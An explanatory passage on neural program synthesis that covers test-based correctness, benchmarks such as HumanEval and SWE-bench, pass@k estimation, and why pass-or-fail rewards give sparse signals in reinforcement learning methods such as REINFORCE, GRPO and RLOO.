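# Neural program synthesis and why pass-or-fail correctness is a hard training signal

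## How do neural networks write programs, and how is a program judged correct?

Program synthesis is the task of producing a program that meets a specification. In neural program synthesis, a neural network writes the program. Today that network is nearly always a large language model, trained on enormous quantities of text, including source code, to predict how a text continues.

People worked on program synthesis before they used neural networks for it. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of deriving a circuit from mathematical requirements, and computer scientists later built systems that took a logical formula as the specification and produced a program with a proof that it satisfied the formula. For a program that returns the larger of x and y, for instance, the formula requires a result that is at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. Few people write such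 formulas for everyday software. Neural synthesis mostly relies on a weaker standard that working programmers also use, which counts a program as correct if it passes every test in a set called the test suite.

Developers use the resulting pass-or-fail verdict to measure and train their models. It is a hard signal to learn from, but code-writing models are now strong. When researchers at Berkeley deleted the key code behind 48 published computer science papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote replacements that beat the original code in 28 cases, as Faisal reported in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (2026). Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project.

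### What the program has to satisfy

The simplest specification is a list of input-output examples. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, uses the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), from which most people would guess that the program squares its input. A network could respond to these pairs by writing out the rule P(x) = x², which is program synthesis. It could also learn to return 100 for the input 10 without producing any code, which Kant calls program induction. Kant points out that someone who sees only the answers cannot be sure whether the rule is squaring or something close to it. Written code can be read and checked, but infinitely many programs fit any three pairs, including one that just stores the three answers.

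A problem statement with hidden tests leaves the model less to guess about what the program should do. The best-known early collection is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Each problem gives the name and arguments of a Python function and a short English description of what it should do, and the model writes the body. Unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, then call the function on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. The model's input does not contain these tests, though the description may include an example or two. Programming contests judge human competitors in the same way.

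A specification can also be a repository, meaning all the files of a software project, together with a bug report or feature request. This is more realistic than a self-contained exercise, which is rare in professional work. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built 2,294 such tasks from 12 popular Python projects for *SWE-bench*. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and selected those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing.

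The model receives the report, which averages 195 words, and a codebase that averages 438,000 lines. It has to return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The human fix edited about 33 lines on average, so much of the task is finding where to edit. A patch succeeds only if it applies to the code and every associated test then passes. These are the fail-to-pass tests, which expose the problem, and a median of 51 others, which check whether the rest of the software still works.

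In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 percent of the SWE-bench tasks. By February 2026 OpenAI was retiring a 500-task, human-checked subset as a measure of frontier models, because some tests were flawed and tasks had leaked into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). The same rule for success is still used. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a software-repair system, applies it to Python and Java projects, and the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists further variants for issues that involve images and for longer tasks.

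### How a model writes a program, and how it learns to

A language model writes code the way it writes any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given the specification and the code so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. The loop stops at a preset marker. One of the markers used for Codex was the start of a new function definition.

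Nothing in this loop checks whether the code works. Coding agents put the loop inside a larger one, in which the model can also open files, run commands and read the results before it writes more. An attempt is one complete result sampled for a problem, whether a single program or a whole agent run.

Because the draws are random, two attempts at the same problem usually differ, and one may work while the other fails. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the likeliest tokens. Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized Codex model did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt at each problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100 attempts and only one had to work, since higher temperatures produce more varied programs.

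For each problem, a model therefore has a success probability p, the chance that one attempt passes every test. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems for which Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The problem at 0.9 asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The one at 0.005 asks for a function that decodes a string after another function has rotated its characters in groups of three. Both can be solved in a few lines.

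Model developers have two main ways of raising p. The first, supervised training, uses existing programs. Given the text of a program up to some point, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. Codex learned this way from 159 gigabytes of Python files. A second round of training on correct standalone functions, which are closer in form to the HumanEval problems, raised the share of those problems solved on the first attempt from 28.8 to 37.7 percent.

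Reinforcement learning needs a way to score programs but no reference program. The model writes several attempts, and the test suite gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure, usually a policy-gradient method, then makes higher-scoring attempts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning from tests provides only one number for the entire program, however long it is, whereas supervised training provides a target for every token.

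### A small example with two kinds of reward

Suppose the task is to write a function `longest_run(s)` that returns the length of the longest unbroken run of one character in the string `s`. This program is correct:

```python
def longest_run(s):
    best = run = 0
    prev = None
    for ch in s:
        run = run + 1 if ch == prev else 1
        best = max(best, run)
        prev = ch
    return best
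```

It reads the string character by character, adds 1 to the current run length while the character stays the same, resets that length to 1 when the character changes, and stores the longest run length so far.

Now take two wrong programs. The off-by-one program is identical except that the fifth line ends in `0` instead of `1`, so every run comes out one short. The counting program takes a different approach:

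```python
def longest_run(s):
    return max((s.count(ch) for ch in s), default=0)
```

It finds the most frequent character and returns how often that character occurs anywhere in the string, whether or not the occurrences are next to each other. Five tests give these results:

| Input | Right output | Correct program | Off-by-one program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `""` (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
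| `"a"` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `"aab"` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `"abbbc"` | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| `"aabaa"` | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Tests passed** | | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Binary reward** | | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pass-rate reward** | | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The two rewards in the last rows follow the definitions in Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. Suppose a problem has K tests, and let s₁, …, s_K record the results for one program, each equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The pass rate is then

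r = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K.

The pass-rate reward is r itself. The binary reward is 1 if r equals exactly 1, and 0 otherwise.

Binary reward gives the two wrong programs the same score. Pass-rate reward gives them different scores, but in an order that a programmer might dispute. The counting program earns 0.8 even though it uses the wrong method and would need a rewrite, while the off-by-one program, which uses the right method and needs only a one-character fix, earns 0.2.

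People use the phrase "exact match" in several senses. It can mean that a program has the same text as a reference program. By that measure, the off-by-one program is nearly perfect, while a correct solution built on Python's `groupby` function would score badly. Chen and colleagues rejected text matching because a reference program has a large and complex space of equivalents that look different. They also computed BLEU, a score of textual overlap, for Codex's programs and found that correct and incorrect programs had heavily overlapping scores. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still tracks CodeBLEU, a variant that also compares the structure of the code, as a smooth gauge of whether training is stable, but never uses it to choose between models.

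"Exact match" can also mean the right output on one test or the right output on every test. The counting program gives the right output on four tests, but only the correct program does so on all of them. Pass-or-fail correctness requires an exact match on every test, and this is the signal that is hard to learn from. Passing every test still doesn't guarantee correctness on every possible input, and a poor test suite can reward an incorrect program. Without the string `"aabaa"`, for example, the counting program would have earned a binary reward of 1.

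### Measuring success over several attempts

Since a model's attempts vary, researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes every test. If the probability p that a single attempt succeeds were known, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the Codex problem with p = 0.005, a hundred attempts would give about a 39 percent chance of at least one success.

In practice p is unknown. One could sample k attempts and see whether any passes, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues, who took the measure over from earlier work, introduced the estimator that has since become standard. Sample a larger number n of attempts, count the c that pass, and compute

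pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. For a whole benchmark, one averages the result over the problems.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts, 2 of them pass, and we want to estimate pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain neither success. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, which is 0.2 here.

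Putting the observed 0.2 straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.67, but this shortcut is too low on average. The curve (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so an unlucky sample, with fewer passes than p would predict, lowers the result by more than an equally lucky one raises it. The estimator is unbiased, and the two nearly agree when there are many attempts. For 50 passes in 200 attempts, an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), pass@10 is 0.948 by the estimator and 0.944 by the shortcut.

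A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can pick out the attempt that works. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that already has the tests. A programmer using autocomplete doesn't have those tests. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval problems with one attempt and more than 70 percent when the oracle could choose from a hundred. So for many of those problems, the model could already produce a correct program but usually produced a wrong one.

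## Why not simply train the model to copy correct programs?

Supervised training on correct programs seems to avoid the whole difficulty. The network gets a target for every token, and nobody has to run any tests. For each problem the developer supplies one reference program with tokens t₁, …, t_L, and training lowers a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log p(t₁) − log p(t₂ | t₁) − … − log p(t_L | t₁, …, t_{L−1}).

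Each p is the probability the network assigns to the next reference token, given the specification and the reference tokens before it. The sum is the negative log of the probability of the whole reference program, so lowering it makes that one exact text more likely.

### One problem, many correct programs

Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, gave the main flaw of this method the name program aliasing. Many different programs satisfy a specification, but the loss treats all of them except the reference as mistakes. For the `longest_run` task, this program is as correct as the one with the loop:

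```python
from itertools import groupby

def longest_run(s):
    return max((len(list(g)) for _, g in groupby(s)), default=0)
```

Python's `groupby` splits the string into unbroken runs, and the function returns the length of the longest. Suppose the loop version is the reference. One model writes the `groupby` version 90 percent of the time, the loop version 5 percent of the time, and a wrong program otherwise. It is correct 95 percent of the time, and its loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. A second model writes the loop version 30 percent of the time and wrong programs the other 70 percent. Its loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. By this measure the second model is much better, though it writes correct programs far less often than the first.

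The same thing happens with single tokens. The loss rises by 2.3 if the network gives the variable name `best` a probability of only 0.1 because it gives `longest` a higher one. It rises by the same amount if the network gives a probability of 0.1 to the `1` at the end of the fifth line, but only this second error can make the program fail its tests, because a `0` there would break it.

Bunel and colleagues also point to exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. During training the network always continues the reference program, but in use it continues its own output, including any mistakes it has already made.

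Adding a few more references per problem would help a little, but a demonstration never shows whether some other answer is also right. In *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where a learner cannot succeed without that information. Every question has the same three possible answers, 1, 2 and 3, and there are two possibilities for which are correct. In the first, 1 is correct for every question, and so is either 2 or 3, depending on the question. In the second, 2 and 3 are correct for every question and 1 never is. A learner that can check once whether 1 is correct can then answer every question correctly, using 1 if it is and 2 if it isn't. But if the demonstrator never shows 1, a learner that copies demonstrations cannot work out which possibility holds, however many it sees. The case is contrived, but a test suite does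 provide this kind of information, because it can check an answer that nobody demonstrated.

### Why a test result gives no slope to follow

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, so the test result can't simply replace the loss. Training computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the supervised loss because token probabilities change smoothly with the weights.

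Test results don't change smoothly. Replacing the `0` in the off-by-one program with a `1` turns a failing program into a passing one, with no step in between, because Python cannot run a line that ends in 60 percent `0` and 40 percent `1`. A small change in the weights doesn't change the text of any given program, so it doesn't change that program's test result.

In the mid-2010s several groups built interpreters that could run such mixtures by making each instruction act on probabilities over values instead of the values themselves. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) compared gradient descent through such an interpreter with constraint solvers, conventional search tools that use no neural network. The solvers performed far better. The paper proved that, for one simple problem, gradient descent faces exponentially many local optima, where no small change helps even though a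 better solution exists elsewhere. Adding noise during training reduced this problem, but gradient descent still performed worse than the solvers.

What does change smoothly is the chance of passing. Let p(z) be the probability that the model writes program z, and let R(z) be its binary reward. The success probability is the sum of p(z)R(z) over all programs, and its gradient is

∇ Σ p(z) R(z) = Σ R(z) ∇p(z) = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z).

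The last step holds because ∇log p(z) = ∇p(z)/p(z). The result is an average over programs that the model writes, so one can estimate it by sampling programs, running the tests and averaging R(z)∇log p(z). The reward enters only as a number, so there is no need to differentiate the interpreter. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

In this simplest form, a passing program contributes the same gradient as if it were the reference in supervised training, and a failing program contributes nothing. The model in effect copies whichever correct programs it happens to sample. This deals with aliasing, but only if some sampled programs pass.

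### An early comparison on a robot language

Bunel and colleagues tested the two kinds of training on Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Karel has loops and conditionals but no variables. The researchers generated random programs and ran each on random grids to produce six input-output pairs. The network saw five pairs and had to write a program that also worked on the sixth. It first learned from reference programs, then from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for matching all six pairs and 0 otherwise.

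| Training | Correct (1 million examples) | Same text as reference | Correct (10,000 examples) | Same text as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.9% | 39.9% | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Then REINFORCE on random samples | 68.4% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Then reinforcement learning with beam search | 75.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% | 17.6% |
| The same, also favouring varied and fast programs | 77.1% | 32.2% | 24.2% | 16.6% |

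The third row is the clearest evidence that aliasing had been reducing accuracy. With the large training set, the share of programs that matched the reference text fell from 39.9 to 8.2 percent, while the share of correct programs rose. With only 10,000 examples, reinforcement learning doubled the share of correct programs.

However, plain REINFORCE made the results worse, and on the small set it destroyed what the model had learned. Bunel and colleagues note that sampling from a pretrained model tends to produce the same few programs repeatedly. Beam search produces distinct candidates by extending many partial programs at once and keeping the most probable ones. The gains also came with some loss of variety. When the model could offer 50 programs and only one had to be right, supervised training alone scored 86.4 percent, compared with 83.5 percent after reinforcement learning with beam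 search.

Bunel and colleagues also tried blocking tokens that would break Karel's grammar. A handwritten syntax checker barely helped the supervised model on the large set (72.1 percent) and hurt it on the small one (9.8 percent). A checker the network learned raised the small-set score from 12.6 to 17.0 percent but lowered the large-set score to 69.4 percent. They suggest that the learned checker was also picking up which programs were likely. With a million examples, a larger network did better than either checker, at 73.7 percent.

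Every reinforcement learning run in the table started from a supervised model. Bunel and colleagues could not get good performance when they started from an untrained network.

### Starting from nothing

An untrained network writes nearly random programs, and almost none of them pass, so there is almost nothing to reinforce. This is called the cold-start problem, and researchers tried several ways around it.

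*Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues, 2018) used no reference programs. Its network wrote programs in BF, a language with eight one-character commands. The method keeps a list of the ten best programs found so far, trains the network to copy them, samples new programs from the network, and updates the list. This is supervised training on references the model generates itself. Later work uses the same idea to fine-tune language models on their own passing programs.

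Abolafia and colleagues ran each method 25 times on each of 26 tasks, such as reversing a list or adding two numbers, with up to 20 million programs per run. Priority queue training found a program that passed the training tests in 13.0 of the 25 runs on average, compared with 8.6 for a genetic algorithm, 3.3 for policy gradient and 2.5 for random search. Priority queue training never succeeded on nine of the tasks.

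In these runs, Abolafia and colleagues based the reward on how close each output was to the right one. They considered binary reward too sparse, since a correct program may have only zero-reward programs around it. They also remark that random search could find BF programs with some reward, which gave the method somewhere to start. Simmons-Edler, Miltner and Seung (2018), in *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search*, similarly based their reward for assembly code on how far the program's results were from the target values. They state that the method needs a reward that increases gradually towards the solution.

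In *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples*, Chen, Liu and Song (2017) broke the problem into stages. Their network had to learn to parse, which means turning the text of a small programming language into a tree that shows its structure. It did this by issuing instructions to a simple stack machine, but the training data did not include the right instruction sequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck on solutions that fitted only some of the examples.

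The first phase takes one example at a time and searches for a few instruction sequences, typically three to five, that produce the right tree. The second phase picks one sequence per example and checks whether a single network can learn them all. If it can't, the sequences picked for the examples it got wrong become less likely to be picked next time. For a toy language with 24 training examples, searching one example at a time instead of jointly reduces the number of combinations from about 10¹⁶² to about 6 × 10¹⁰.

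Training also moved from short inputs to long ones, with each lesson starting from the network the previous lesson had produced. The resulting parsers were 100 percent accurate on inputs 500 times longer than the training examples. Without this curriculum, accuracy on inputs longer than the training examples was zero. But the approach relied on a good deal of human design: a machine built for parsing, a hand-made curriculum, and a reward based on how closely two trees matched.

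Most groups kept a supervised stage. In *Neural Program Synthesis by Self-Learning*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to imitate automatically generated assembly programs and then applied reinforcement learning, citing both aliasing and sparse reward. On tasks built from five-line programs, their full system solved 12 percent, compared with 2 percent for imitation alone. It also searched ahead while writing programs, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the improvement.

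### Right answers for the wrong reason

A program that passes the training tests may still fail on other inputs. In the BF experiments, the average number of successful runs fell from 13.0 to 5.7 when Abolafia and colleagues added held-out tests. On five tasks, priority queue training found programs that passed the training tests, but none of them passed the held-out tests.

Researchers who train models to turn sentences into programs call these spurious programs. They produce the right output on the given examples for the wrong reason, as the counting version of `longest_run` does when no test contains a string like `"aabaa"`. *From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an instruction to move a man wearing a yellow hat to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program finds the man by his hat and moves him to the left of the person in the blue shirt.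 A spurious one moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which happens to give the same result in the example picture. A model that learns from the spurious program will link "yellow hat" with red shirts.

Guu and colleagues found at least 1,600 programs per example, on average, that produced the right result, and almost all were spurious. Training tends to reinforce these spurious programs. An untrained model gives short programs far higher probability than long ones, and a policy-gradient update weights each passing program by its current probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99 percent of the update and is sampled even more often in the next round.

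They added randomness to the search and weighted all passing programs more equally. On the task about people in hats and shirts, accuracy after five instructions was 46.2 percent, compared with 33.9 for REINFORCE and 32.5 for a standard likelihood method, which had learned to refer to people only by their position in the row. Equal weighting still rewards spurious programs, but it works partly because the correct reading of "yellow hat" recurs across many examples, while the spurious readings follow no consistent pattern and tend to cancel out.

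Adding examples to each specification helps more directly. In the dataset used by *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017), programs output only true or false about an image, so a wrong program can easily be right by luck. But each sentence comes with four different images, and a program with random outputs would be right on all four only one time in 16. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) compared how the candidate programs behave when executed and discarded those that differed strongly from the majority. This improved existing systems, although a majority vote cannot help when most candidates share the same mistake. Modern test suites run many more checks per program but still accept some wrong programs.

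### What pretraining changed

Large language models largely removed the cold start for everyday programming. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for code, solved none of the HumanEval problems. GPT-J, an open model whose training text was about 8 percent code from GitHub, solved 11.4 percent on the first attempt, and the largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent. A Codex model one-fortieth that size solved 13.2 percent.

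These models learned by copying, with the same loss as before. Aliasing probably does less harm at this scale because the training files contain many solutions to similar tasks, written in different ways, so the network learns to spread its probability over several of them. Reinforcement learning can then start from a modest success probability. On the HumanEval problem that Codex solved with probability 0.005, an average of one attempt in 200 would still pass. In the BF experiments, by contrast, there were about 10⁹⁰ possible programs and the network started with no prior training. Pretraining serves the same purpose as the supervised stage did for Karel, but for a very wide range of problems and in real programming languages.

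### What copying still does well, and where it stops

Copying remains the better method when good programs are available and the model cannot yet write its own. It needs no tests, and it works even when the model's success probability is zero. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives theoretical support for copying when the demonstrator is always right and their behaviour belongs to a known set of N possibilities. After m demonstrations, likelihood training has an error rate of at most a constant times (log N)/m, and no method can do better in general.

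The guarantee fails if the learner knows only that the rule for correctness comes from a small set. Suppose either 0 is the only right answer to every question, or 0 and 1 are both always right. If every demonstration shows 0, both rules fit, and a learner that maximises likelihood can still answer 1 to a new question. Joshi and colleagues designed a different learner that succeeds in this setting. A real neural network would probably still answer 0, since it generalises from similar questions, so the example shows a gap in the guarantee more than a likely failure in practice.

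The demonstrator can also be another model. In distillation, a stronger model writes solutions and a weaker one learns to copy them. This gives the weaker model a target for every token, even on problems where nearly all its own attempts would fail. The developer can also test the solutions before training and discard those that fail.

However, copying can take many more demonstrations when the demonstrator makes mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that cutting the learner's shortfall to a tenth takes about ten times as many demonstrations if the demonstrator is flawless, but can take a hundred times as many if it is not. In the paper's example, the demonstrator gives the right answer only slightly more often than a wrong one, so the learner needs a lot of data to tell which is which. A learner that may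 submit two answers can submit both, so it doesn't need the extra demonstrations.

In all of these results, the model is measured against the demonstrator. The model may sometimes do better than the demonstrator, but it isn't trained to. Copying also requires that someone or something has already solved the problem, and often no one has. In test-driven development, for example, programmers write the tests before the program, so at that point a model could learn from whether its own attempts pass but would have no program to copy.

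## Why does a pass-or-fail verdict teach so little per attempt?

Reinforcement learning can keep improving a model after imitating example programs stops helping, but when the model rarely passes, most of its attempts change its weights little or not at all.

### The average update shrinks with p

REINFORCE follows the gradient of the success probability, ∇p = Σ p(z) R(z) ∇log p(z), in which only passing programs count. For a passing program z, p(z)/p is the probability that the model wrote that particular program, given that its attempt passed. Taking out a factor of p therefore gives

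∇p = p × g,

where g is the average of ∇log p(z) over passing programs, each weighted by how often the model writes it.

If the model were trained to copy its own correct programs, the update would be g. REINFORCE multiplies that update by p. On the HumanEval problem that Codex solved with p = 0.005, the average update is therefore g/200, but about 199 attempts in 200 contribute nothing and one contributes its full gradient.

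If no attempt passes, training has nothing to reinforce. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) conclude that no refinement of policy gradient solves this problem when neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer.

### How GRPO and RLOO score a group

Most current methods sample a group of attempts at each problem and compare them. They replace the reward in the update with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline. A baseline that doesn't depend on the attempt itself leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all programs add up to 1, so

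Σ p(z) ∇log p(z) = Σ ∇p(z) = ∇1 = 0.

A good baseline makes the updates less noisy. It also gives failing attempts a negative advantage, which makes the model less likely to write them again.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) uses the group's mean reward as the baseline and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

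Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 passes. The mean is 1/16, so the passing attempt is 15/16 above it and each failing attempt is 1/16 below it. The standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16), or about 0.242. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives the passing attempt an advantage of 3.87 and each failing attempt an advantage of −0.26.

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and doesn't rescale the result. In the same group, the passing attempt gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each failing attempt gets 0 − 1/15, or about −0.07.

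| Passes in a group of 16 | GRPO: passing attempt | GRPO: failing attempt | RLOO: passing attempt | RLOO: failing attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 1.00 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.80 | −0.27 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.07 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives that if a share q of the group passes, GRPO's advantages are √((1 − q)/q) for a pass and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a failure. A rare success therefore gets a large weight, which partly makes up for the factor p but also means that a single program can dominate the update, even if it passed the tests by luck. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation because this weight grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero, though within a group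 of G attempts it can't exceed √(G − 1), which is 3.87 for 16 attempts and about 16 for 256.

Li and colleagues write that GRPO's estimates are more stable than RLOO's but, unlike RLOO's, can be biased. The choice between them made little difference when they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model both ways with binary reward. The model solved 40.6 percent of held-out programming problems on the first attempt after GRPO and 41.0 percent after RLOO.

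### Changing the weight of rare successes

Davis and Recht show that, with very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise the arcsine of √p instead of p. At p = 0.01, its average update is about 0.1g, compared with 0.01g for REINFORCE.

Maximising log p would remove the factor p, because ∇log p = ∇p/p = g. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) approximates this with a small code change that divides the summed gradients of the passing attempts by the number of passes instead of the number of attempts. If nothing passes, the update is zero.

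With this method, the average update is g times the chance that the group contains at least one pass. For p = 0.001 and 16 attempts, that is about 0.016g, compared with 0.001g for REINFORCE and about 0.004g for GRPO. The average update is still small because about 98 groups in 100 contain no pass.

Tajwar and colleagues report that their method outperformed GRPO and RLOO on every model and task they tried. Davis and Recht see no reason in principle to prefer the logarithm or any other rescaling of p. For a single problem, all of these goals have the same solution, p = 1. They differ in how much weight they give each problem when a model trains on many at once.

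### When every attempt gets the same reward

If all 16 attempts fail, the group's mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The problem then contributes nothing to the update, however much computing time the attempts took. The same happens when all 16 pass, since each reward equals the mean of 1.

A group gives a signal only if it contains both a pass and a failure. The chance that all G attempts pass is p^G, and the chance that all fail is (1 − p)^G. That leaves

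chance of a signal = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G,

a formula that Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, use to decide which hints make hard problems useful for training.

| Success probability p | Chance of a signal, 16 attempts | Chance of a signal, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 99.9% |
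| 0.5 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.999 | 1.6% | 6.2% |

When p is small, the chance that G attempts produce a signal is roughly G × p, so making four times as many attempts gives about four times the chance but takes four times the compute.

An all-fail group doesn't prove that the model can't solve the problem. At a success probability of p = 0.1, all 16 attempts in a group still fail more than one time in six. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) make 256 attempts at a problem before they classify it as one the model can't solve. Even then, a problem with a success probability of 0.01 would go unsolved about one time in 13.

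Groups of attempts that all pass or all fail waste a great deal of computation. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to repair software, with 64 tasks per batch and a group of eight attempts per task. On average, only 25.9 of the 64 groups contained both passes and failures for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 30.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Each training step took about 27 minutes for the smaller model and 39 for the larger.

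Many of the usable groups were lopsided, with one or seven passes out of eight. A group with four passes contains 16 pairs of a passing and a failing attempt to compare, while a group with one pass contains only seven. Zhu and colleagues compared several measures of signal strength, including the number of such pairs, and all of them peak when half the attempts pass. Developers therefore try to choose or adjust problems so that the model succeeds about half the time.

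Zhou and colleagues warn that the formula is optimistic because attempts in a group tend to fail in similar ways. But separate samples from the same model on the same problem are independent, so the formula is exact if p is the success probability for that problem. It is too optimistic when p is an average over problems. Suppose a model solves two of a hundred problems half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success probability is 0.01, so the formula gives 14.9 percent, but only 2 percent of groups would contain a signal. Attempts by coding agents can also be dependent, for example if a server failure ruins a whole group.

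Training could still push the model away from the programs in an all-fail group if it used a fixed baseline instead of the group mean. This would make those 16 wrong programs less likely, but far more wrong programs could take their place.

### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory gives a separate limit. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information, so unlikely events carry more. At p = 0.01 a pass carries 6.6 bits, but it happens only once in a hundred attempts, while a failure carries about 0.014 bits. The average is the entropy

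H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01 and 0.01 bits at p = 0.001. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. In a 500-token program with a 1 percent chance of passing, the verdict provides at most 0.00016 bits per token.

*bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's blog, compares learning from a verdict with supervised learning when the answer is a single token. If p is the model's chance of answering correctly, seeing the right answer provides −log₂ p bits, which is 6.6 bits at p = 0.01. A verdict provides more information than the answer only when p is above 0.5. The post assumes that each tenfold improvement in p takes about the same amount of computation. If so, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes four roughly equal stages, and in most of them a verdict provides almost no information.

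Even whole training runs receive little information by this measure. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The article applies the same estimate to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, whose verdicts would fit in less than a megabyte.

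If reinforcement learning absorbs so little information, it shouldn't need to train many parameters. Thinking Machines also tested this prediction, using LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on. The smallest possible add-on to an 8-billion-parameter model had about 3 million parameters, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics it did as well as training the whole network. In supervised training, small add-ons fell behind on large datasets. These results fit the estimate but are only indirect evidence for it, because the experiment measured how much capacity the training needed, not how much information the model absorbed.

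Yet reinforcement learning often improves language models quickly. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a post on Beren Millidge's blog, says that strong gains can appear in as few as ten training steps. It suggests that so few bits can have this effect because they all concern success at the task. Much of what a model learns from supervised training, such as variable names, has no effect on whether a program works. The post describes its explanation as speculative and notes that the model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can begin. A trained model may need only a small change, such as more often using a method it already knows. A few bits can be enough for that, but learning a programming language from scratch would take far more.

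### Every token gets the same score

A verdict also doesn't show which part of a program made it pass or fail. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem. In ordinary GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the advantage of the whole attempt. The off-by-one version of `longest_run` has a single wrong token, the `0` at the end of its fifth line. If the attempt's advantage is −0.26, the update lowers the probability of that `0`, but also of the correct loop and the correct return statement.

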